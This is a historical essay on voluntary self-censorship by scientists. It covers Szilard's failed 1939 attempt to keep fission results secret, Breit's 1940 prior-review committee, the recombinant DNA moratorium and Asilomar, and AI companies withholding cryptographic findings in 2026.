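# Voluntary self-censorship by scientists, from nuclear fission in 1939 to Asilomar and findings made by AI

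## Withholding results, pausing experiments and other forms of restraint

Voluntary self-censorship in science is the practice of holding back a result or an experiment for fear of the consequences, when no law requires it. Self-governance is the broader term for rules that scientists set and enforce on their own work without legal compulsion. Self-censorship is uncommon, and two episodes dominate discussion of it. In 1939 and 1940, physicists tried to keep findings about nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, from Nazi Germany. In 1974, biologists postponed some experiments that moved genes between species, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether and how to resume the work. Cryptographers, other biologists and, more recently, AI companies have also tried forms of self-censorship.

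### Four ways of holding back

Withholding means doing the research but not publishing some or all of the results. In February 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard sent the journal *Physical Review* a paper of calculations on nuclear reactors and asked the editors not to print it until further notice, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

Under restricted circulation, scientists share a result only with chosen people or laboratories. A year before Szilard held back his own paper, he and his friends proposed sending fission papers in manuscript to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark while the journals delayed printing. The chosen readers can still check a result and build on it, but any of them could leak it.

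In prior review, authors or editors submit a paper before publication to a committee or agency that can ask for changes or a delay. American journal editors began doing this in 1940, when they sent uranium papers they were unsure about publishing to a subcommittee under the physicist Gregory Breit. Its members considered whether each paper should be published, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project.

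A moratorium, or pause, is an agreed stop to a class of experiments, usually until some condition is met. The standard example is *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in which Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until the hazards had been better evaluated or could be adequately contained.

Scientists combine these forms of restraint. Breit's committee reviewed papers, withheld some of them from print, and planned to pass the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers.

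### The physics and the biology

When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones and release energy. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the lighter elements in Berlin in December 1938, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. Each split also frees two or three neutrons, according to *Moderator*, a glossary entry from the German reactor-safety organisation GRS. If at least one of these, on average, splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. But some neutrons escape, and other atoms absorb some. The new neutrons also move too fast, since slow ones are far more likely to split uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily. Nave's *Water as Moderator* compares this to golf, where a gentle tap works better than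 a full swing when the ball is a few centimetres from the hole. A reactor that relies on slow neutrons therefore needs a moderator, which the US nuclear regulator's *Moderator* (NRC) defines as a material, such as water, heavy water or graphite, that slows neutrons down. The moderator must not absorb many neutrons itself, and experiments at Columbia University in 1939 showed that ordinary water absorbs too many. Whether a chain reaction was possible thus depended chiefly on how many neutrons each fission releases and how many a given moderator absorbs, and these were among the numbers that physicists argued about keeping secret.

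Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. Certain enzymes cut DNA and leave ends that stick to other pieces. A researcher can join a piece to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which multiplies the new DNA as it grows. By 1974 laboratories had put DNA from frogs and fruit flies into *E. coli* and had built new plasmids that carried resistance to antibiotics. Much of the worry was about the choice of host, because strains of *E. coli* commonly live in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Berg and colleagues feared that new DNA might therefore spread among people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. They singled out genes for antibiotic resistance and bacterial toxins, and DNA from animal viruses, including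 viruses that cause cancer.

Another, more mundane reason was that many of the people entering the field were biochemists who treated viruses rather like chemical reagents and lacked a microbiologist's safety habits, according to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But nobody had shown that the experiments had hurt anyone, and Berg's group acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

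### Hiding results or stopping work

Physicists in 1939 tried to keep their results secret while continuing their experiments. Biologists in 1974 instead stopped some experiments and hid nothing, publishing an appeal in *Science* that described the work they wanted others to postpone.

The physicists withheld results, while the biologists paused experiments, because they feared different things. Szilard feared that a hostile government would learn from published results that a bomb was possible. Measuring neutrons in a New York laboratory did not itself endanger the city, and the physicists needed the experiments to find out whether there was any danger at all. Berg and his colleagues feared that an organism might escape from a laboratory whose staff meant no harm, which secrecy would not have prevented.

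These two kinds of restraint also break in different ways. One group that publishes ends a secret for everyone, and it doesn't need a stolen manuscript to do so. It only needs independent rediscovery, which means reaching the same finding without access to the withheld work. That was a live possibility in early 1939, when physicists in Paris and New York separately found that fission releases neutrons. A moratorium is a little more forgiving. A hold-out, meaning a group that could do the experiment and does not join the agreement, adds whatever risk its own work carries, but the other laboratories' restraint still prevents whatever accidents their own experiments might have caused. (The hold-out may also get ahead, of course, and then the others' patience runs short.)

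Withholding also tends to start late. Weart points out that the atomic bomb depended on a series of discoveries rather than a single secret. The first of these, including fission and the release of neutrons, were published before physicists managed to restrict publication of the later ones. In such a case, the value of withholding depends on how much the remaining findings would help someone who already has the published ones.

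The drawback of a moratorium is that it delays or prevents discoveries. Berg's group accepted that scientists would postpone some worthwhile experiments and might abandon others. When researchers withhold a finding they have already made, most of the people who could use or correct it never see it.

### Why scientists normally publish

Withholding results and pausing experiments both disrupt ordinary scientific work, but withholding also goes against one of science's strongest norms. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described the norm that findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. He called this "communism", in the sense of common ownership, and called secrecy its "antithesis". His example of a violator was Henry Cavendish, whom people both admired and disapproved of for not communicating important discoveries.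 Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, reports that later surveys found that over 90% of scientists recognise the norm and that most, though fewer than 90%, consistently follow it.

Openness is useful in practice because other researchers can criticise a published result, repeat the experiment and build on it. If the result stays hidden, they may spend time rediscovering it. Merton attributed the rarity of fraud in science to this expert scrutiny, and he saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest. According to Weart, even the scientists of the 1930s who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries traditionally held that interfering with open criticism would pervert research as well as slow it.

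Withholding a finding can also harm a scientist's career, because a rival may report it first and take the credit. This credit, called priority, goes only to the first to report a discovery, however close the race. Heesen treats it as the means by which scientists advance, and so as the source of their income and standing.

The same race can also make scientists secretive before a discovery is complete, because a published clue may help a competitor finish first. Heesen reports the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that each scientist does better at this stage by hiding work, even though all would gain if everyone shared, so getting them to share takes something like a social contract. Heesen disagrees, arguing that scientists often benefit from publishing early because a big discovery usually breaks into smaller ones and they can claim credit for each. However, when the physicists Schawlow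 and Townes published the theoretical idea behind the laser, they spurred on other teams, and they seem to have lost the race to build one partly for that reason.

Competitive secrecy of this kind is routine, and it ends when the author is ready to publish. A scientist who withholds a result for safety does not know when it can be published. The physicists understood this and tried to protect priority. Under the 1939 proposal, authors would still have sent their papers to journals, which would have certified who was first. Breit told editors in 1940 that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. In 1945 Smyth still only hoped this would happen.

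### What makes restraint voluntary

In the plainest sense, restraint is voluntary if a scientist who refuses to take part breaks no law. Breit's system was voluntary in this sense, and Smyth called it "purely voluntary". But restraint can meet this definition and still involve considerable pressure. During the Second World War, the US Office of Censorship screened periodicals for sensitive information, which from 1943 included atomic energy, but it had no legal power to make them comply. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* explains that a scientist or soldier who gave secret defence information to a newspaper, however, could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917.

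A funding agency can enforce some restraint without a law. After Asilomar, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA research, issued safety guidelines for it. Congress passed no statute on the subject, but the NIH could withhold support from a laboratory that ignored the guidelines. Governments can also be involved without giving orders. In December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. Such an arrangement may be legally voluntary, but it is less independent of government than an agreement among a few physicists.

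### Three questions and the evidence for them

Restraint in publishing holds if every group able to publish a result stays quiet for long enough to matter. A moratorium holds if nobody does the experiment before the condition for lifting it is met.

Accountability is a duty to give reasons to others who can question, overrule or sanction a decision. Merton believed that scientists were accountable to one another because their claims were public and other experts could test them. Withholding a result largely removes that check. People outside science, who might be harmed by the research or miss its benefits, can hardly object to a decision they have never heard of. They can at least read the terms of a public moratorium, although they have no vote on them.

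It is unclear whether this kind of restraint extends to findings made by AI. Human scientists have careers, so they feel pressure to share their results and to publish first. When an AI model makes a discovery inside a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models, the company controls what happens next. It may also be the first to know of any danger. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, argue that AI companies usually become aware of serious risks long before governments can respond. They want a standing forum of developers and outside security experts to replace what they call "ad hoc restraint".

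History offers the most detailed evidence on the first two questions, but it is a skewed sample. Weart had to piece the fission story together decades later from private papers and interviews, because the participants had tried not to leave a public trail. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, first published on Verfassungsblog as *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that technologies people chose not to build leave faint records, and that later observers tend to assume they would never have worked. Maas therefore thinks we underestimate how often restraint happens. Most of the essay's examples are projects that governments dropped, such as weapons programmes, but the problem is surely worse for scientific papers, because historians don't know about the results that stayed secret.

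People like to cite the famous cases, Leo Szilard's effort to keep fission research secret and the Asilomar conference, as successes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, had Katja Grace examine both as possible precedents. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilard and its companion announcement on Asilomar both give the purpose as checking whether the "basic story" was true. A well-documented case can show that restraint was possible in particular circumstances, and often where it failed, but a handful of cases cannot establish how often restraint succeeds.

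Mathematical models can show which agreements would survive if everyone cared only about, say, credit or winning a race, but real scientists may not be like that. Surveys and interviews give more direct evidence of motives, though people don't always act on the norms they endorse, as the figures on sharing suggest.

Much of the evidence about AI comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to reveal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that OpenAI and Anthropic will not publish the methods behind their cryptographic findings. They are also limiting access to the research, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). Outsiders can learn that the weaknesses exist and that the government knows of them, but they cannot judge whether the companies are withholding too much or too little.

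### Timeline

| Date | Event | Form of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 1939 | Szilard and colleagues seek an agreement on fission results | Withholding and restricted circulation |
| Spring 1940 | Breit's subcommittee starts to screen American papers on uranium | Prior review |
| July 1974 | Berg and colleagues call for a halt to two types of recombinant DNA experiment | Moratorium |
| February 1975 | Scientists at Asilomar agree that research should resume under strict guidelines | End of the moratorium |
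| July 1976 | The NIH issues its guidelines | Safety rules tied to funding |
| 1981 | A study group proposes that cryptographers show papers to the US National Security Agency before publication | Prior review |
| January 2012 | Influenza researchers pause work on more transmissible forms of H5N1 bird flu | Moratorium |
| December 2015 | Organisers of an international summit oppose, for the time being, any clinical use of edited human embryos | Call to hold off |
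| February 2019 | OpenAI holds back the full version of its language model GPT-2 | Withholding |
| December 2024 | Scientists warn against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules | Call to hold off |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws | Restricted circulation, of a model |
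| April 2026 | More than 100 experts meet at Asilomar to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons | Talks on safeguards |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI disclose that they have found cryptographic weaknesses, but not how | Withholding |

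## The letters and cables of 1939: why the fission agreement failed

Szilard tried to keep work on chain reactions secret years before anyone knew that uranium could split. In 1933, after fleeing Nazi Germany for England, he realised that an element which released two particles for each one that struck it might sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a British patent on the idea in 1934 and pressed the government to keep it secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

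Szilard explained his ideas to one of the army's research directors in September 1935. Coombes (1935), the War Office's Director of Artillery, then told Szilard's representatives that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret". The Admiralty took the patent instead, and it stayed secret until 1949, when the Ministry of Supply (1949) agreed that the restriction could end. The army's response was understandable, since Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved as he needed, and Weart points out that the mechanisms he was considering at the time would not have worked.

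A patent could not stop other physicists from doing experiments and publishing the results. In 1935 Szilard therefore also wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, to propose an early version of the 1939 scheme, in which physicists would share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected little success, predicting that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists received the idea poorly, as he had expected. They disliked scientific secrecy and suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents.

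In a 1945 letter reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*, Lindemann recalled that Szilard had wanted scientists to agree not to help put chain reactions to lethal use, whereas the 1935 letter was about who could see results. Lindemann may have been thinking of another conversation, or he may have misremembered after ten years. Much of the evidence about 1939 comes from people recalling events 20 or 30 years later.

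### A letter that did not ask for secrecy

In December 1938 Szilard gave up on chain reactions and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. After hearing about fission, he cancelled the withdrawal by telegram on 26 January 1939. By then he was in New York with no job. He thought the fragments of a split uranium nucleus must release neutrons, and he wanted to warn the two men most likely to have the same idea. One was Enrico Fermi, who had just fled Italy for Columbia University. The other was Frédéric Joliot, who ran a nuclear laboratory at the Collège de France in Paris.

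Like Szilard, the Columbia physicist John Dunning was thinking about secrecy. His group had just confirmed fission, and on 27 January he wrote in his notebook that they had "agreed to keep it rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy might mean internationally (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). But Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had announced the discovery of fission at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and by 28 January it was on the front page of a Washington newspaper.

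Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. Their surviving correspondence begins in 1937, when Joliot offered Szilard the use of new equipment in Paris. Szilard explained that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and then perhaps bombs that would be extremely dangerous, "particularly in the hands of certain governments". Some physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but they had not reached a conclusion. If they did, Szilard would send a cable, and he was writing so that Joliot would understand it. He called the letter "merely a precaution, and we hope an unnecessary precaution".

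In his letter, Szilard invited Joliot's opinion but did not ask him to withhold anything, though he later remembered doing so. In a note kept with the letters, he described having suggested that Joliot "collaborate with us in keeping any positive results secret". In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if neutrons appeared. The mistake is understandable, since Szilard wanted secrecy, but it makes the French look worse than they were.

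Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did. He mentioned that he was trying to understand fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but he wrote nothing about secrecy. The French now had good reason to expect that if they held back their results, Fermi would publish first. Weeks passed and Szilard's cable did not come. Lew Kowarski, who was working on fission with Joliot and Hans von Halban, testified in 1967 that the three of them supposed the idea had probably lapsed and "simply published."

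### Which assumption was cautious

Fermi left secrecy out of his letter because he had already rejected Szilard's proposal. When Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, told him about it, he answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, and Fermi explained that there was only a remote possibility that fission would release neutrons and allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

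Szilard thought this first conversation already contained their whole disagreement. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard's later remark that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about how to act as war approached.

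Fermi and Szilard were guarding against different mistakes. Fermi did not want to raise a false alarm, and he held that publication was basic to scientific morality. Szilard's plan required Fermi to give this up because of a danger he thought would probably never arise. Szilard was more afraid of missing a real danger. He also thought it much more likely than Fermi did that fission would release neutrons, but as Rabi saw, even a ten per cent chance was enough to worry about if the result could be a bomb in Hitler's hands.

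Szilard may still have been wrong to seek secrecy, because secrecy is only worthwhile if it has some chance of working, and several good physicists doubted that it had any. But I think he had the stronger argument about timing. The measurement that would show whether the danger was real was also the result he wanted to hide. If physicists waited for proof before discussing secrecy, more than one laboratory would already have the proof when they began to negotiate, and this is roughly what happened in March.

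Most of this account comes from Szilard, and it may make Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. Weart repeats a story that Fermi had already estimated how large a hole a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan, though he did not expect the uranium to explode.

### Neutrons in Paris and New York

On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn took only an afternoon to detect neutrons coming from uranium, using a rented gram of radium. Fermi detected them with a different experiment. The French got their results at almost the same time. In *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, a 1964 conversation published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Kowarski recalled that one of the two French experiments gave its result eight days before Fermi's and the other eight days after.

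Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released, so finding some neutrons did not settle the question. The Columbia group estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day anyway. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian refugee, met Fermi in Washington and urged him to keep the results secret. After a long discussion Fermi said, as Szilard remembered it, that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would go along with the majority. The other two both favored secrecy, so Fermi arranged for the journal to hold the papers indefinitely, although he still thought the policy wrong.

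The arrangement was in trouble almost at once, because *Nature* had just printed the French team's first note, reporting that fission releases neutrons. Weart dates the note to 16 March, while a footnote in *The Intellectual Migration* gives 18 March. The later date is almost certainly right, because *Nature* was a weekly and 18 March falls exactly five weeks before the 22 April issue, which carried the next important French paper. Science Service, an American news agency, summarised the note on 16 March, perhaps from an advance copy, which may explain the earlier date.

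Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number that mattered, the neutrons released per fission. He also thought that Columbia's silence could persuade Joliot to withhold his results too, because the French would otherwise be sharing their work with Columbia and getting nothing in return. Fermi was unconvinced, and they agreed to let George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decide.

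### The telegram of 31 March

Szilard and his friends did not wait for Pegram. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist and a close friend of Halban's, sent Halban a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. This was the first actual request to the French. Weisskopf explained that American physicists had sent papers on the same subject to the *Physical Review* before the French note appeared, but were holding them back for the reasons in Szilard's February letter. He asked whether Joliot would do the same.

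The telegram then set out the scheme. Scientists would submit their papers to journals and share the manuscripts among laboratories in four countries, but the journals would not print the papers "until it is certain that no harmful consequences to be feared".

This was a sensible design for a telegram, but it left out who would decide that the danger had passed and how they would know. Weisskopf was asking the French to stop publishing for an unknown time, on the judgement of people he did not name.

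The plan already had a good deal of support. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, promptly backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society's journal to cooperate. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's Hungarian friends, wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge asking him to help Blackett. Wigner stressed that the matter was urgent because American physicists might lose out if they held back their papers while others published.

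Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought that military experts would learn of important results anyway. He still agreed to take part and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing anything on the subject, though he apparently did not post it immediately.

In Washington, Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution promised to withhold its future papers. John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*, also joined. Because nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office, he could put any newcomer who submitted work on fission neutrons in touch with the others.

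Weart judges that the effort came "within an inch of success", which seems a bit generous. Pegram had not decided, Fermi wanted to publish, and according to Szilard so did the rest of the Columbia group. The plan's promoters had not settled the policy even at Columbia, where most of their own results came from. Still, they had won over a great many people in a very short time, and France was the main holdout.

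### The French refusal

The French team of Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied by cable on 5 April that they had received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised. They called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late. They had learned the previous week that Science Service had told the American press on 24 February about work by Richard Roberts, a member of Tuve's group.

Szilard answered that Roberts's work was harmless and that his group had since promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French were willing to delay their papers or thought that everyone should publish. Joliot's final answer was "my opinion is to publish now."

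The order of these last cables is clear, but their dates are uncertain by a day or two. Weart says that Szilard replied the day after the first French cable, which would be 6 April, and that Joliot answered the same day, but Weart later dates the final exchange to 7 April. A typed copy of Szilard's reply is dated 5 April.

The first French note appeared on 18 March, thirteen days before anyone asked Joliot to delay a paper. He refused in April. The usual short account treats the publication and the refusal as one event and gets the order wrong. Badash and colleagues write that Joliot's team submitted its paper on neutrons "disregarding Szilard's plea for censorship". Szilard himself wrote in *America 1938 through November 1940*, a draft memoir, that his attempt collapsed "when Joliot in Paris published his results and declined to cooperate".

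The refusal concerned later work, above all the paper that the French sent to *Nature* on 7 April, which estimated how many neutrons each fission releases. The criticism is fair for this later work, because by then Joliot knew what Szilard feared, knew that Columbia was holding its papers, and had received a specific request.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. Szilard cabled Joliot that the decision followed from Joliot's answer, and the papers appeared in the *Physical Review* of 15 April. Two decades later Szilard gave another explanation, that Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news was already out. In fact Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Weart adds that Pegram, who did not know how many people Szilard's friends had recruited, thought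 secrecy hopeless. These explanations are broadly compatible, but only the one Szilard cabled to Joliot dates from 1939.

Szilard was in no position to resist. He did not work for Columbia, and Pegram formally invited him to be a guest of the department, only until 1 June, in a letter dated 6 April, during the exchange with Paris. Rabi had warned him that his position at Columbia would become impossible if he alone held out for secrecy.

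### Joliot's reasons

Joliot explained his last cable in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He wrote that he had felt very awkward about Szilard's request, because he was certainly one of the first to understand the reasons for it. But people Szilard had not reached were also working on fission, he said, and newspapers and journals in France and abroad had already explained clearly what it meant for energy. He called these "the only reasons" for the cable. He supported an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

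Historians draw the other motives they give largely from recollections, many of them Kowarski's. A letter like Joliot's is good evidence of what he knew on a particular day and of what he was willing to tell a disappointed colleague. But he may have left some motives out, and if he wanted to publish first, he would hardly have said so to a rival.

Recollections can supply what polite letters omit, but the people recalling these events already knew about Hiroshima and who had received the credit. Kowarski testified in 1967 to an American board on patent compensation, which was not an entirely neutral setting for discussing who published what. His interviews in *Oral history interview with Lew Kowarski* date from 1969 to 1971, at least thirty years after the cables. Szilard told his version to visitors while his wife ran a tape recorder, and his account contains small, ordinary errors. He remembered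 borrowing $2,000, using it to rent the radium and then finding the neutrons, but the cheque was dated 9 March, six days after the experiment.

Weart reports that Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. This must have made him reluctant to withhold his work, but it probably wasn't the deciding reason. He told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, and French scientists did withhold their work on fission after war broke out in September. Fermi also objected on principle, but he had agreed to delay publication.

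One reason the agreement failed was that the French distrusted the people proposing it. According to Weart, as far as the French could tell, this unprecedented pact came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. That somewhat overstates their obscurity, since Joliot knew Szilard, and Weisskopf had mentioned that he was contacting Blackett and Dirac. But Weisskopf said only that "various physicists" were holding back papers, without telling the French that Fermi was one of them or that Bohr had agreed. The one letter the French had from Fermi suggested that he was competing at full speed. A cable signed by Fermi or Bohr might have changed the answer, and the failure to use their names looks to me like the biggest avoidable mistake.

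If the French waited to publish and somebody else did not, they would lose the credit, and with it perhaps the money to develop nuclear power. Joliot had reason to worry about both. *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018) describes how he and his wife, Irène Curie, had come close to discovering both the neutron and the positron, but others explained what the couple had seen. French laboratories had also struggled for funds throughout the Depression.

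The telegram offered some protection, since a journal could certify when a paper arrived. But a certificate held by an editor would not have impressed a ministry or an industrial partner much, and it gave no protection against a scientist who refused to join and published openly. Joliot mentioned none of this in his letter. It probably mattered more than he admitted, though nothing he wrote at the time proves it.

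Roberts had seen neutrons that the radioactive fragments gave off over several seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French had measured the neutrons released in fission itself. Science Service confused the two in its release of 16 March, calling the French result "comparable with, and a confirmation of" the earlier American one. So the French believed that the Americans had already announced, and taken credit for, the result they were now asking Joliot to keep quiet.

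The misunderstanding affected the first French reply, which mentions the February report. But Szilard corrected the misunderstanding in his next cable, and Joliot still chose to publish. In his letter, Joliot relied on a broader point about the press, and he was right. Newspapers and magazines had been discussing atomic power and explosives since February. Some of the excitement even came from Columbia. The writer of the February release kept in touch with the physicists there and quoted Fermi as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. But the newspapers did not have a good figure for the number of neutrons.

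The French thought that nuclear power was much closer than nuclear weapons. They were right about the kind of bomb then under discussion, which would have used tons of ordinary uranium. Nobody had seriously considered separating a large amount of uranium-235, and nobody knew about plutonium, the other material that would work. Doubt about a bomb made it easier for the French to refuse the plan, but Bohr and Fermi were just as sceptical and both went along with it.

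The French doubted that secrecy would work. They expected manuscripts circulating among four countries to reach Germany or the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions anyway. They also assumed that many laboratories were racing towards the same result. Joliot had recently experienced this. When he confirmed fission in front of Kowarski on 26 January, he remarked that others had surely done it already, and Otto Frisch had already confirmed it in Copenhagen.

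Fewer laboratories were looking for neutrons from fission than the French imagined. Weart counts only Columbia as doing a similar experiment, although Badash and colleagues quote early February letters from Berkeley saying that Luis Alvarez was looking for neutrons too. Joliot's demand that an agreement include every relevant laboratory was therefore less hopeless than it sounds, at least outside the dictatorships. But German laboratories were also likely to start looking for neutrons. If he meant to include those laboratories, no agreement could have met his condition and still kept the results from the Nazis.

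The evidence suggests that Joliot did not expect others to keep quiet and thought that doing so himself would hurt him. Szilard might have reassured him about the others by sending his promised cable in February or by getting Fermi to sign something, but Fermi's views would have made either difficult.

### What the April paper set off

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate by Joliot's team of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, and Columbia's estimate was two. The French overestimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was, and the paper persuaded many physicists that one was a real possibility.

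In Germany the response came within days. On 24 April the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office in Berlin about a possible explosive. Separately, the physicist Georg Joos alerted the Reich Ministry of Education after a colleague gave a talk on using uranium for energy. The ministry arranged a conference for 29 April, where the participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. When war began, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted entirely to fission, according to Badash and colleagues.

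The British moved just as quickly at first. George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College in London, warned the government, and on 26 April the minister coordinating defence asked colleagues to obtain whatever uranium the Belgians had. Thomson also began experiments. But Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe a bomb was feasible, and the work nearly stopped before new calculations revived it in 1940.

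The French paper's influence on Soviet scientists is less clear. Igor Kurchatov and other physicists wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium around this time, and Weart thinks the paper may have prompted them. Badash and colleagues are more confident that Soviet scientists were reacting to it, but they rely partly on a report that the physicist Igor Tamm told students the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a city.

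The timing leaves little doubt that the paper triggered the German letters. How much time secrecy would have gained is less certain, but a delay of some months seems plausible. German physicists already knew from the first French note that fission releases neutrons, and a capable laboratory could have estimated how many. The scheme would at least have given British physicists the French manuscript privately, while the Germans would have had to do the work themselves.

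Without an agreement, physicists went back to deciding individually what to publish. In June the German scientist Siegfried Flügge published a review of the field that described how a large enough mass of uranium might explode. That same month Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, hesitated to publish a paper on how much material a chain reaction would need. He published it after convincing himself that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain one.

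Szilard did not answer Joliot's letter until 5 July. He regretted that they had failed to agree on a common policy, but he thought that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, physicists might still be able to stop certain kinds of publication and set up "a sort of second line of defense". In 1940 Breit's committee provided such a defense, but only in America.

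## The American censorship of 1940 and what it changed

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its physicists kept publishing almost as freely as before. By the summer of 1940 they had largely stopped too, although in 1939 many of them had thought secrecy hopeless or improper.

Much of the change came from the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley, admitted that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but he now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The 1939 pact had failed because Joliot's team in Paris refused to take part, and the war had now stopped that team from publishing. An American who held back a paper no longer had to worry that the French would publish the same result.

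### The government declines to act

Szilard first tried to get the government to take charge. In the autumn of 1939, President Roosevelt had appointed a committee on uranium after Szilard and his friends sent the president a letter signed by Albert Einstein. The committee was led by Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped Briggs would also act on secrecy, and he added money to his old scheme.

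Szilard wrote to Briggs that a physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself" should not have to give up publication without some compensation. He suggested supplementing these physicists' university salaries, perhaps from a special fund. Weart thinks Szilard was answering objections from the younger men at Columbia. Szilard was right that the burden was unequal, since Fermi already had a Nobel Prize and could wait, while a new graduate needed papers to get a job. A salary supplement would have solved only part of this, because future employers still would not have known what the graduate had discovered.

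Briggs's committee was nearly inactive and left the matter to the physicists. When it met in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the scientists working on uranium get together and impose whatever censorship they felt was necessary, with the government imposing none.

Briggs was a little more helpful in private. On 23 May Szilard wrote to Tate at the *Physical Review* that Briggs had asked him to delay his papers on chain reactions. Szilard told Briggs that this followed the course they had agreed on in April. Briggs would not make a rule, but he would let a scientist say that a government committee had made a request, which Szilard had not been able to tell Joliot.

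### Holding papers one at a time

The first paper Szilard held back was his own, the reactor calculations of February 1940. They showed a strong possibility that a reactor would work, and Weart thinks publishing them would have greatly stimulated research in several countries. Tate accepted the paper in April and asked Szilard to shorten it, but it did not appear.

In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, even though it was already in proof. Szilard had wanted to pay physicists like Anderson.

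Anderson and Fermi had also been measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Carbon, in the form of graphite, was the most convenient moderator available, and their figure was encouragingly low. When Szilard suggested keeping it secret, Fermi "really lost his temper", as Szilard remembered it. But Pegram, who had let Columbia publish in 1939, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to withhold the number. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he gave way to his colleagues, as he had in 1939.

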